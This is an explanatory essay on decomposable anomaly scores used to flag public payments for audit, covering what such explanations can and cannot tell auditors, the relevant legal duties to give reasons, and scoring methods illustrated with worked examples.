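# Decomposable anomaly scores as explanations for auditors of public spending

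## What an audit flag is and what it means for a score to be decomposable

An anomaly score is a number that measures how unusual a record is compared with a reference group of similar records. Audit bodies and anti-fraud units compute such scores for payments, suppliers, health-care providers and benefit claims, and give the highest-scoring records to a person to review. Each of these records is a flag. A flag is only a reason to look, because the highest score may belong to an entirely proper payment. An anomaly score is usually called "decomposable" if it splits exactly into named parts, such as how far a price is from the usual price, or how many separate levels a supplier's payments fall into. People who design these scores believe the parts show an auditor why a record stands out and what to check first.

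Several kinds of reviewer receive flags. Supreme audit institutions are national auditors, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reports to Congress. Inspectors general oversee a particular department or programme. Programme-integrity units, often private contractors, monitor one stream of spending, and local councils have their own auditors and counter-fraud staff. The volumes can be large. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC), a body of US inspectors general, reported in 2026 that its investigative support had contributed to more than 1,200 investigations with over 24,000 subjects. Most audit institutions are at an earlier stage. OECD's *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, which draws on consultations with 15 institutions, found that experiments with anomaly detection are expanding but that a gap remains between pilot projects and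 operational use.

### From data to finding

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people, is a well-documented example of the whole path. It pays more than one billion claims a year to over 1.4 million providers, and reviewers generally check fewer than 1% of claims by hand, according to GAO's *CMS’s Use of Data Analytics to Identify and Prevent Fraud* (2026). CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, operates a Fraud Prevention System that assigns each provider a risk score based on its billing. Some of the system's models detect sudden spikes, and others compare a provider with peers in the same specialty or area. High scores become leads for regional contractors, whose staff triage them by deciding whether each lead suggests fraud, and open a case if it does. Investigators then interview patients and providers, visit premises and read claims. If they find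 evidence of fraud, they refer the case to the health department's inspector general, and the Department of Justice may prosecute.

A score alone does not establish fraud, which is for a court or another adjudicator to decide. CMS officials also told GAO that the agency has no authority to deny an individual claim on analytics alone. But a supplier can face serious consequences long before a verdict, even if the suspicion turns out to be mistaken. In 2023 and 2024, CMS suspended payments to 15 providers that had allegedly billed more than $4 billion for urinary catheters nobody needed or received. CMS says the suspensions stopped over 99% of the money from being paid.

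Every two years, Scottish public bodies submit payroll, pension, creditor and council tax data to the National Fraud Initiative, which compares records within and between bodies and returns "matches", such as one person in two full-time jobs. A match comes from a rule and does not measure how unusual a record is, but staff treat it much like a flag, reviewing it, investigating if necessary and recording the outcome. External auditors monitor their progress. Audit Scotland's *The National Fraud Initiative in Scotland 2026* (2026) put the outcomes of the latest exercise at £21.7 million, of which £6.0 million was actual overpayments and additional income and the rest was estimates. It also found that some bodies could follow up matches sooner and with better focus, and attributed this to the complexity of the work and the availability of staff. The Isle of Anglesey County Council, which takes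 part in the Welsh exercise, notes that a match does not necessarily mean fraud, error or overpayment, and that participants need not look at every one. Reviewers have limited time, so they choose which matches to examine first.

Even a confirmed flag does not always lead to a finding of fraud. In testimony to Congress, *Fraud and Improper Payments*, GAO's chief scientist Sterling Thomas (2026) distinguished improper payments, which an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount, from fraud, which requires wilful misrepresentation. Flags are also commonly caused by plain data errors. Babarytskyi, Bilova and Babarytskyi (2026), in *Explainable Detection of Anomalous Unit Prices in Public Procurement*, screened food purchases in Prozorro, Ukraine's public procurement system. Of the 54 items that their annotation confirmed as worth attention, 31 were data errors, such as the total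 for a whole lot entered as the price of one unit. A language model did the annotating under a written protocol, and a non-expert human checked only 80 of the 400 sampled items, so these confirmations carry less weight than a professional auditor's would. Auditors still want to know about data errors, because they can hide or simulate overpricing, but they handle them quite differently from fraud.

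### Why many scores learn without labels

A supervised model learns from past cases already marked as fraudulent or clean. An unsupervised model has no such marks, so it learns what is usual in the data and measures how far each case is from that. Unsupervised scoring is popular, even though *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection* (2025) reports from earlier research that supervised models often detect financial fraud better.

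The main problem is that confirmed labels are rare. Most insurance claims are never investigated, and *CleverCatch* (Mozafari, 2025) describes labelling in health care as expensive and slow. In one of GAO's examples, a federal court in Florida sentenced a man in 2025 to 12 years in prison for obtaining nearly $27 million from Medicare for unnecessary medical equipment. The docket number dates from 2021, so a model trained only on verdicts could not have used the case until about four years after it began. By then, other fraudsters may well have changed their methods.

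Labels also reflect past enforcement. Each year CMS sends its contractors a letter naming the services and schemes they should focus on. Confirmed cases will tend to be concentrated in those services, and a model trained on them would learn where investigators looked as well as what fraud looks like. The scoring tool can also bias the labels. Babarytskyi and colleagues found that annotation confirmed more of an earlier system's flags when the system's decision was shown than when it was hidden. They consider this consistent with anchoring, in which seeing a score or verdict pulls a person's judgement towards it. If those verdicts are then used for training, the model learns partly from its own earlier output.

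A score built without labels can miss careful fraudsters, who make their records look ordinary, and can flag anomalies that aren't fraud. It is also hard to check how well the score works, because counting hits requires knowing which records were fraudulent. Christodoulides (2026), in *The payment heterogeneity index*, gives the lack of confirmed labels as the reason for choosing an unsupervised score of suppliers' payment patterns and for putting interpretability ahead of predictive accuracy. This is reasonable, but auditors must then rely on the explanation where they would otherwise rely on a measured hit rate, so the explanation itself needs testing.

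### What most flags turn out to be

Suppose an office screens 10,000 payments, of which 1% are irregular. The detector catches 60% of the irregular payments and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. There are 100 irregular payments, so it catches 60 and misses 40. There are 9,900 proper payments, so it flags 495 of them by mistake. The office now has 555 flags, and its precision, the share of flags worth pursuing, is 60/555, or about 11%. In general, if p is the share of payments that are irregular, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of proper payments that it wrongly flags, then

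precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

Catching more of the irregular payments barely improves precision. A detector that caught all 100 of them but still wrongly flagged 5% of proper payments would reach a precision of only 17%. Cutting the wrong flags from 5% to 1% instead would raise precision to 38%, because proper payments so heavily outnumber irregular ones. The 1% share of irregular payments is an assumption, and real offices seldom know the figure. GAO has no reliable estimate of fraud in Medicare. *U.S. GAO's Fraud Estimates* (Donovan, Dunahoo and colleagues, 2026) describes GAO's first government-wide estimate, which dates only from 2024 and puts annual losses at three to seven percent of federal spending. That is a share of money, which could be very different from the share of payments.

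So roughly eight flags in nine are false, and reviewers mostly dismiss them. If triage takes half an hour per flag, the office spends about 278 hours on the batch, including about 248 on proper payments. A stated reason that let reviewers clear each false flag in ten minutes would save 165 hours, far more than faster review of the 60 true flags could save. But such a reason can also make it easier to dismiss true flags. If reviewers wrongly dismissed one in ten of those, they would miss six more irregular payments, on top of the 40 that the detector had already missed. Explanations cannot help with those 40, because they were never flagged.

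A good reason for a flag therefore has to help an auditor close a case as well as pursue it. "Unusually high payment" gives little help with either. With "High because of one payment in March, which the ledger codes as capital works", the auditor can look up the relevant contract and perhaps close the case.

### Two senses of "decomposable"

"Decomposable" has an informal sense and a mathematical one, and a score can meet one without meeting the other. The informal sense comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which describes decomposability as one of several ways a model can be transparent. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. This is a weaker requirement than simulatability, Lipton's term for being able to work through the whole model in one's head. But the inputs must still make sense individually, so a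 model with anonymous or heavily engineered features is not decomposable, however simple its arithmetic. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies the idea to additive models, in which a reader can plot and study the effect of each feature separately.

Lipton also warned against accepting the notion blindly. The weights of a linear model look intuitive, but they can depend on which other features are present. Vaccination may be associated with higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The weight on the number of invoices a supplier sends could likewise change sign when contract size is added to the model.

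The mathematical sense comes from Ji, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *AR-Pro*, a paper on explaining anomalies in images and sensor readings. An anomaly score s is linearly decomposable if, for every record x with n features,

s(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + αₙ(x) + β(x).

Each α is the anomaly score for one feature, and β is a remainder that isn't attributed to any single feature. For example, some detectors learn to compress normal records and rebuild them. They rebuild unusual records badly, and the score is the sum of the squared gaps between the real and rebuilt values. If a payment has gaps of 3 for its amount, 1 for its timing and 0.5 for the supplier's invoice count, the score is 9 + 1 + 0.25 = 10.25, and the amount contributes about 88% of it. β is zero in this example, but not in some detectors based on probabilities. When β is large, the individual features account for only part of the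 score.

This definition requires only that the feature scores add up to the total, so they need not be meaningful. Any score would satisfy it if one divided the score by n and called each share a feature score. The definition also does not require α₁ to depend only on feature 1. Even in the rebuilding example, the detector uses the whole record to rebuild the amount, so odd timing can enlarge the part labelled "amount".

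A decision tree, by contrast, can meet Lipton's definition of decomposability because each branch can have a plain description, even if the tree's output is not naturally a sum of feature scores. A decomposable audit score needs parts that both add up exactly to the total and have names an auditor understands. The score can also be a product of its parts, since taking logarithms turns a product into a sum.

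Many detectors have no such parts, so their users calculate contributions afterwards, which is called post-hoc attribution. *A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* (Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen, 2023) contrasts this with detectors that are interpretable from the start. The Prozorro ranking model combines hundreds of small decision trees, and its developers divide each risk score among 19 features using Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over the possible orders of adding features. These contributions also add up, in this case to the difference between the item's risk and the average risk of a background sample. Both kinds of explanation may look the same on an auditor's screen, as a list of names and numbers, but the numbers in a score built from parts are steps in calculating that score, while post-hoc numbers come from a further calculation with its own choice of background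 and its own approximation error.

### The claim, and three ways it could fail

The argument for decomposable scores is roughly that named parts tell an auditor why a score is high, which saves effort and makes the decision to pursue or dismiss a case defensible. Christodoulides describes the payment index as "fully decomposable for audit-trail explanations". Medicare's contractors make a similar point about saving effort, saying their models are meant to direct investigators to the evidence a case will need, such as interviews or medical records. On defensibility, the president of EUROSAI, the European organisation of supreme audit institutions, warned in a speech reported by the State Comptroller of Israel (2026) that an audit may not stand up legally if nobody can trace how an AI system reached its conclusions. These are statements of purpose and concern, and none measures whether named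 parts deliver the benefits.

The parts of a score are faithful if they match what the scoring method did. Li and colleagues give an example of an unfaithful explanation. A bank's fraud detector responds to unprecedentedly large payments or new locations, but the explanation attached to a flag is that the payment happened at midnight. That may be true, but it is not why the detector raised the flag. Exact decomposition does best on faithfulness, because anyone can check that the parts add up to the score.

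The parts of a score can add up correctly without meaning what their labels say. Suppose the largest part is labelled "price deviation", and the auditor takes it as a sign of overcharging. If a clerk had typed a lot total into the unit-price field, the parts would still add up to the score, but the auditor would be investigating the wrong thing. Ji and colleagues make the related point that, for anomalies in general, a person may know where in a record the anomaly lies and still be unable to say why it is one.

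Testing whether a score's parts improve decisions requires comparing reviewers who see the parts with reviewers who see only the flag, on cases where the right answer is known. Operational statistics are a poor substitute. CMS, for example, tracks the leads and administrative actions that each of its models produces. This is a sensible way to decide which models to keep, but it cannot separate the value of the explanation from the value of the flag itself.

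## Deciding what the reason for a flag must do

An office must state what reasons are for before anyone can test whether they help reviewers. It should write that statement before it chooses a scoring method. Otherwise the method tends to determine what the reasons are for. For example, a team that has built an additive score will show auditors a list of contributions because that is what the score produces.

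An auditor who receives a flag may want to know why the score is high, what in the record is unusual, what caused the anomaly, or whether the record breaks a rule. A list of contributions to the score answers the first question completely and the second partly, but it doesn't identify the cause or show whether the record breaks a rule.

### One payment, four questions

Suppose a council pays a cleaning contractor £42,000, five days after the invoice, and this is the contractor's third payment that month. The reference group is all the council's payments to cleaning contractors. They average £12,000, with a standard deviation of £10,000. They usually go out 25 days after the invoice, with a standard deviation of 10 days, and a contractor usually gets two payments a month, with a standard deviation of one. The score adds up the squared distances from these averages, measured in standard deviations:

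s = ((42,000 − 12,000)/10,000)² + ((5 − 25)/10)² + ((3 − 2)/1)² = 9 + 4 + 1 = 14.

The council flags every payment that scores above 8.

The score is high because the amount contributes 9 of its 14 points, the speed of payment 4, and the number of payments 1. This explanation is complete, and anyone with the ledger can check it.

The contributions only partly show what is unusual in the record. They show that the amount is large for this group, but not whether the contractor cleaned more rooms or charged more for each, because the ledger holds only a total. The score also treats each feature separately. If large payments are normal for big contractors and fast payments are normal for small ones, the combination may be unusual here, and no component measures it. The list also can't include anything the score leaves out, such as a change to the contractor's bank details the day before.

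The contractor may have cleaned a flooded school over a weekend, or sent one invoice for several months of work. It may have charged for cleaning that never happened, or a clerk may have typed £42,000 instead of £4,200. All of these produce the same contributions, 9 + 4 + 1, because the contributions depend only on three numbers in the ledger. Presenting the contributions more clearly would not show an auditor which of these happened.

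Whether a payment breaks a rule depends on the contract price, who approved the order, and whether the council had to invite competing bids. The score uses none of these. A £12,000 payment on day 25, one of two that month, scores exactly zero even if the officer who approved it secretly owns the firm.

*Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles for Fraud, Waste, and Abuse Review* (Park and Brociner, 2026) reports the same limit with Medicare claims. Park and Brociner work for Falcon Health, which runs a fraud-review system. They first tried forecasting each provider's billing and treating a large forecast error as a reason for review. The error measured how far billing had moved but did not separate growth, new services, replaced billing codes, incomplete data and possible misconduct. They now describe each provider by its total billing and by each procedure's share of that total, so the amount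 billed for a procedure is the product of the two. If billing for knee braces rises from $10,000 to $40,000, an analyst can then see whether the whole practice grew fourfold or braces went from 5% to 20% of an unchanged $200,000 total. This describes what is unusual much better, but Park and Brociner accept that claims alone cannot establish why a provider's behaviour changed.

### Clear rules that still need a justification

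An exact breakdown easily passes for a fuller explanation than it is. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, draw a distinction that helps explain why. They call a model inscrutable if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot follow them in practice. They call it non-intuitive if people can follow its rules but cannot tell a sensible story about why those rules should hold. They borrow an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast. Anyone can follow that rule, but it is unclear why it would work.

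An inscrutable model needs a description of its rules, while a non-intuitive one needs an explanation of why it has those rules. A decomposition provides only the description. The cleaning score is not inscrutable, since it has just three terms, but its decomposition doesn't explain why fast payment should count towards a flag. The score adds 4 points for fast payment whether officers are colluding with suppliers and hurrying their invoices through or the council has promised to pay small firms within ten days.

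Choosing the components of an audit score by hand, and including only those that make sense, helps but carries a risk. Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually rely on intuition to get from a description of a rule to a judgement that it is sound, and that they seldom acknowledge doing so. An auditor who sees a familiar label such as "fast payment" will have an explanation ready and may not notice that nobody has checked it. Selbst and Barocas recommend documenting how a model was developed, including the options its developers rejected. For an audit score, that means a written reason for every component and for its weight.

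In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of work in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, the computer scientist Tim Miller concluded that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than some other event. Miller calls this other event the foil, and people often leave it unstated.

An anomaly score's built-in foil is the average of the reference group, but an auditor who knows the contractor may have a different one in mind. Suppose that last month the council also paid this contractor £38,000, as the third payment of the month, but after the usual 25 days. That payment scored 2.6² + 0 + 1 = 7.76, just below the threshold. The auditor may ask why the council flagged this month's payment and not last month's. The scores differ by 6.24 points, of which 2.24 come from the amount and 4 from the speed.

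The amount is the main reason when the foil is the reference group, with 64% of the score, and the speed is the main reason when the foil is last month's payment, with 64% of the difference. Both answers are correct, but an auditor who sees only "amount: 64%" will probably start with the size of the payment, even though large payments to this contractor are nothing new. This is easy to fix in a score like this one, because subtracting one list of contributions from another gives the answer for any foil the auditor chooses.

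### Is a partial answer enough for triage?

One might reply that none of this matters at triage, because the score only has to put the right cases in front of a person, and the investigation will then establish the cause and the rule. Park and Brociner take roughly this view. They want an analyst to see why a provider entered the queue and what to look at next, and they leave intent to the investigators. This division of labour is sensible for flags that somebody goes on to investigate.

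But reviewers dismiss most flags at triage, and no later stage then supplies what the reason left out. A reviewer who dismisses a flag has also already judged that its cause is probably innocent.

The partial answer may also steer the investigation that follows. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) warns that examiners rely too much on risk scores and gravitate towards familiar fraud patterns, and it treats both as predictable when people make decisions under pressure. Ugale directs the Program Integrity Alliance, a US non-profit concerned with public spending. If the warning is right, an auditor who reads "amount" will check the amount, find an invoice for £42,000, and close the case without asking whether the cleaning was done.

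The reply therefore holds only if the reviewer can get the missing fact quickly and the supplier is not harmed in the meantime. For the cleaning payment, the reviewer would start with the work order, which would show a flood at the school if there was one. If no work order records a flood, that would be a good reason to open a case. The contributions can help an auditor choose that record, but only if somebody has already written down the common innocent causes of a large payment and where to confirm them.

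What the reviewer needs also changes from stage to stage.

| Stage | What the reviewer needs | What the contributions supply | Example: the cleaning payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing the flag | An innocent cause, and a record that confirms it | The feature that needs accounting for | A work order for flood cleaning that matches the invoice |
| Asking for information | The first record to request | A pointer, if the office has linked each component to a record | The work order and an itemised invoice |
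| Writing up the decision | A reason that a colleague can check later | The values, reference group and threshold on that date | "Amount 9, speed 4, count 1; threshold 8; work order seen" |
| Making a finding | Evidence of what happened and of the rule it broke | Very little | Site logs, contract rates, approval records |

The written reason for a flag deserves more care than it usually gets. For US federal agencies, it may be a legal record. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* lists reliance in decision-making among the circumstances that affect whether AI material is a federal record, so a breakdown that a reviewer relied on to dismiss a flag could well qualify. Offices also cannot count on reconstructing the reason later. When Park and Brociner compared the review rankings of adjacent quarters, the correlations were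 only 0.262 and 0.237, so a colleague who recalculates the score next year may get a different ranking and different reasons.

### Why a score is a lead and not evidence

GAO's *Government Auditing Standards*, known as the Yellow Book, set the rules for audits of US federal bodies and of many state and local ones. They require auditors to support their findings with evidence that is sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant, valid and reliable. The International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions applies nearly the same test in ISSAI 100, its statement of the fundamental principles of public-sector auditing, requiring enough evidence to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable.

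By this test, a score of 14 is decent evidence that the cleaning payment was unusual for its group. It is very poor evidence of overcharging, since an honest charge for a weekend of flood cleaning would also score 14. It can't corroborate the ledger either, because the council calculated it from the ledger, so if a clerk mistyped the amount, the score would be wrong too.

The Yellow Book also breaks a finding into four elements, which are the condition (the situation the auditors found), the criteria (the law, contract or standard that should have governed it), the cause and the effect. An audit's objectives determine which of these it needs. The condition includes what was unusual in the record, and the criteria and the cause match the auditor's questions about rules and causes. But no element corresponds to "why is the score high?", the one question that a decomposition answers in full.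 A decomposition also can't establish the effect, because the auditor must know what this job should have cost to state the council's loss, and the average cleaning payment doesn't show that.

Both sets of standards call for auditors to assess risk when they plan their work, and an anomaly score is one way to do it. An audit report can explain that the team selected a payment because it scored 14, but the finding has to rest on other evidence.

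### Legal duties to give reasons

An office may also owe reasons to a court, or to the person it flagged. An early court test involved SyRI, a Dutch government system that linked personal data held by many public bodies and produced "risk reports" on people who might be breaking the rules on benefits, taxes or employment. The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

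As the State described it, SyRI was a decomposable score. Each risk indicator added points, with less probable indicators adding more, and a total below a fixed cut-off produced no hit. The court still ruled against the legislation. The State kept the indicators and the model secret, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their conduct, so the court could not verify the State's description or see how the indicators had been validated. The judges found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report.

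A list of contributions would have met only part of this objection. It would have let a person dispute a particular indicator, but the court also wanted to know which objective facts justified inferring a higher risk. Points for improbability don't show that, since a rare circumstance may be innocent. The court was also worried about bias, partly because the State had used SyRI only in "problem districts".

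The court also held that a risk report significantly affected the person concerned even if no investigation followed. The authorities could store the report for two years and tell the police and prosecutors about it on request. This suggests that a flag can do harm before anybody acts on it, contrary to the common view. However, the ruling is about individuals' personal data, so it has little bearing on a score for companies' invoices.

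A case five years later concerned an Austrian mobile operator that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which was in effect a list of contributions with every entry the same. An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient. The explanation also did not fit the outcome, since the score the firm sent her indicated very good credit standing.

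In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

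An additive score makes it easy to work out what amount would have avoided the flag, which a list of contributions alone does not show. In the cleaning example, speed and number of payments add up to 5 points, which leaves 3 for the amount before the score passes 8. The square root of 3 is about 1.73, so the council can tell the supplier that it would not have flagged a payment below about £29,300, an explanation the supplier can understand and dispute.

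Post-hoc attributions don't generally allow this subtraction, because the model may respond differently once an input changes. Because of the words "actually applied", any mismatch between explanation and model is also a legal problem. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, argue that post-hoc explanations have very little value for policymakers who want transparent automated decisions. They prefer interpretable models where appropriate, and accept that some will be less accurate.

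Many audit flags fall outside this right. It belongs to natural persons, not limited companies, and covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A flag that starts a genuine human investigation is probably not such a decision, but that depends on how much reviewers rely on the score. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the same court held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. If staff stopped a sole trader's payments whenever the anomaly score passed 8, a court might well treat the score as the decision.

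The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which Annex III says include those that public authorities use to decide whether people may receive or keep essential benefits, or must repay them. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard it when necessary. Article 86 gives people adversely affected by certain high-risk systems a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it.

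Contributions would help staff interpret the output, as Article 14 requires, but would not by themselves reduce over-reliance on it. Under Article 86, they would explain part of the system's role in a decision. The main elements of a decision to reclaim a benefit also include the caseworker's findings and the rule she applied, which no score contains.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has postponed much of this. Article 14 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Article 86 was not postponed, so it has formally applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and it is unclear whether anyone can use the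 Article 86 right before then. Scoring companies' invoices is not on the Annex III list, and the Act's preamble excludes tax and customs authorities' administrative systems from the law-enforcement category.

The White House budget office, OMB, set the current US federal rules for agencies' use of AI in a 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's rights or access to government services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used as a principal basis for detecting fraudulent use of government services. Agencies must test high-impact systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them and train staff to interpret the output. Where appropriate, agencies must also give affected people access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

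None of these minimum practices requires an agency to explain an individual result. OMB does want agencies' policies to favour models that are "inherently more explainable, where possible", and an appeal is more useful to people who know why the agency flagged them. But showing people a list of contributions is neither necessary for compliance nor enough to achieve it.

One way an agency can avoid the rules is to determine in writing that the output is not a principal basis for its decisions. Recent guidance on recruitment suggests how broadly this exemption might apply. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM, the federal personnel agency, considers tools that support the evaluation of applicants probably not high-impact. A fraud unit could make the same argument about flags that only start a human review, although OMB has said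 that human oversight alone does not take a system out of the high-impact category. When FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had met the 3 April 2026 deadline, some had complied, others had reclassified uses, and a few appeared to have missed it.

OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that consist only of human-written rules, but it does not exclude any system for being too simple. The cleaning score is a borderline case, because people chose the formula but the averages come from the data. GAO is exempt because the statute that OMB uses to define an agency excludes it, and the memorandum does not bind state and local auditors.

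### A checklist to complete before choosing a method

1. State which of the four questions the displayed reason answers, and tell reviewers which ones it leaves open.
2. Name the reference group, and let reviewers compare a flagged payment with one of their own choosing.
3. For each component, write down why it is in the score, its common innocent causes, and the record that would confirm them.
4. Show what change in the record would have kept it below the threshold.
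5. Save the values, threshold and version of the method that the reviewer saw, together with the reviewer's own reason for the decision.
6. Forbid findings and payment suspensions that rest on the score alone.
7. Settle what the office will tell a person it has flagged, and make sure that any vendor must disclose the method to a court or regulator on request.
8. Decide how the office will measure whether reviewers make better decisions with the reason than without it.

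## Building a score from named parts

Most decomposable scores are sums. The parts added may be red flags, distances from an average, or measures of how rare each value is. For the same data, the choice of parts can change which record comes first in the queue and which part looks like the main reason for a flag.

### Counting red flags

In procurement, a red flag is a feature of a tender that often goes with favouritism, such as a single bid. The simplest score is the number of red flags on a contract. A weighted average keeps the score between 0 and 1:

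s = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Each indicator c runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and the weights w add up to 1. A flag's contribution is its weight times its indicator.

A prominent example is the corruption risk index. *Uncovering High-Level Corruption* (Fazekas and Kocsis, 2020) calculates it for 2.8 million contracts from 28 European countries. The paper defines corruption in procurement as keeping other companies away from a contract, without good reason, to favour a chosen bidder, so its flags are signs that somebody restricted competition. A later version covers 4 million contracts in 32 countries from 2011 to 2021 (Quality of Government Institute, University of Gothenburg, *Corruption Risks Indicators*).

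Suppose an index has four equally weighted flags: a single bidder, no published call for bids, a very short deadline, and unusually long eligibility criteria. A contract with the first two scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. This score is useful because an auditor can confirm each flag in the tender file without knowing any statistics. But a contract with the other two flags also scores 0.5, and it needs a different enquiry. An unpublished call often attracts only one bidder, so the first two flags may count one event twice.

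Blank fields can also distort the score. If a clerk forgot to record the deadline and the index averages the remaining indicators, the first contract has two flags out of three and its score rises to 0.67. The contract moves up the queue even though the procurement was no worse.

QoG reports that the index, averaged over many contracts, agrees with established country-level indicators of corruption. In Hungary, where the index began, firms with higher scores were more profitable and more likely to have politicians as owners or managers. These findings are decent evidence that the flags measure something real on average, but much weaker evidence about a single contract with a score of 0.5, and they don't establish which of the two flags an auditor should look into.

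### Adding distances from an average

Many features of a payment, such as its size, are not simply present or absent. For these, a designer can add up squared distances from the reference group's averages, as in the score for the £42,000 cleaning payment:

s = z₁² + z₂² + … + zₙ², where z = (value − average) / standard deviation.

That payment scored 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. If the designer had added the distances without squaring them, the total would be 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and the amount's share would fall from 64% to 50%. Neither version is more correct. Squaring gives the largest distance more weight, so a display of "amount: 64%" partly reflects a choice that the auditor never sees.

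Standard deviations are also misleading in small groups with one very large value, which are common in public spending. Suppose nine payments are £10,000 and the tenth is £110,000. The average is £20,000 and the standard deviation is £30,000, so the tenth payment lies 3 standard deviations above average. If the tenth payment were £1,010,000, it would still lie exactly 3 standard deviations above average, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the payment's distance from the average. In a group of N records, no record can lie more than √(N − 1) standard deviations from an average that includes it. With ten payments the limit is 3, so a rule that flags only payments beyond 3 standard deviations would never flag any. The usual remedies are to leave a payment out of its own reference group or to measure its distance from the median.

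### Adding up how rare each value is

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ECOD*, avoid averages altogether. For each feature, their method finds the record's tail probability, which is the share of the reference group with a value at least as extreme. If 2 suppliers in 1,000 charge as much as this one or more, the tail probability is 0.002. The method then multiplies the tail probabilities together, on the assumption that the features are independent. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

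s = −log p₁ − log p₂ − … − log pₙ

With natural logarithms, a value at the middle of the group contributes 0.69 to the score, one in the top tenth at least 2.30, and one in the top hundredth at least 4.61. Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest 4.61 as a possible threshold for telling a user which features stand out.

A value can be extremely low or extremely high, so ECOD calculates three totals. The first uses the low tail for every feature, and the second uses the high tail. The third picks a tail for each feature based on which side of its distribution stretches further. The final score is the largest of the three totals. The contributions still add up exactly to the score if the display uses the tails from that total.

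Under this rule, the third total usually counts large amounts and late payments, because amounts usually have a longer tail on the high side, and so do payment times, since a few invoices take months to pay. A payment in the top 1% for size and the bottom 1% for days taken is unusual in both respects, but none of the three totals counts both. Its score is about 4.6, while an equally large payment in the top 1% for days taken scores about 9.2. An office that worries about hurried payments would have to choose the tail for payment time by hand.

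Tail probabilities also don't reflect how far a value lies beyond the next one. In a group of 100 suppliers, the one with the highest price has a tail probability of 0.01 and contributes 4.61, whether its price is £1 or £1 million above the next highest. So on any feature without ties, one supplier in the 100 will always reach the suggested threshold.

A closely related method, the histogram score, divides each feature's range into bins. For each feature, it takes the share of records in the same bin as the record being scored, then adds up the negative logarithms of these shares. This can catch a value that is rare without being extreme. Suppose a council pays either £50 or £200 for a home visit, in about equal numbers, and one visit costs £120. The tail probability is about one half, so ECOD adds only 0.69. If just 0.2% of visits fall in the bin around £120, a histogram score adds 6.21.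 But a bin wide enough to include the £200 visits would hide the £120 visit, and Li, Zhao and colleagues object to histograms because someone has to tune the bins.

In tests on 30 public datasets against 11 other detectors, ECOD had the best average results. On average, it scored a randomly chosen outlier above a randomly chosen normal record about 82% of the time. It did worse on datasets where the outliers had values similar to those of normal records on every feature, as expected from its design. The datasets include cell samples, satellite images and spam, but no public payments, so the ranking of methods is only a starting point for an audit office.

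The evidence for the explanations is one worked case, a malignant breast cell sample in which three of nine features reached the 99th percentile. One of these was "mitoses", a grade for how much the cells are dividing. Its contribution to the score was correct, but the paper misinterprets the label. It takes a high value as a sign that the cells reproduce by mitosis rather than meiosis, when breast tissue doesn't divide by meiosis.

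### Two suppliers with nearly equal scores

Suppose an office scores suppliers on three features, using the high tail for each.

| Part | Supplier A: tail probability | A: contribution | Supplier B: tail probability | B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit price | 0.002 | 6.21 | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| Number of invoices | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| Share of payments in March | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.03 | 3.51 |
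| Total | | 10.82 | | 10.52 |

The totals are nearly equal, but the two suppliers need different enquiries. For A, the auditor should compare the price on the invoice with the price in the contract. She may find overcharging, or that a clerk typed a lot total into the unit-price field, and one or two documents will probably settle which. For B, she has no obvious document to request and should first check whether it is in the right reference group. Perhaps B repairs boilers, and the office has compared it with maintenance firms that work evenly through the year. Emergency call-outs in winter would then raise all three values at once.

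A maximum rule scores each supplier by its largest part alone, which gives A 6.21 and B only 3.51. Among 10,000 ordinary suppliers whose three features are independent, about 14 would have a total at least as high as A's and about 18 a total at least as high as B's, so both suppliers are rare by total. But about 60 would have a largest part at least as high as A's, and about 873 would have one at least as high as B's, so under a maximum rule the office would almost certainly never look at B.

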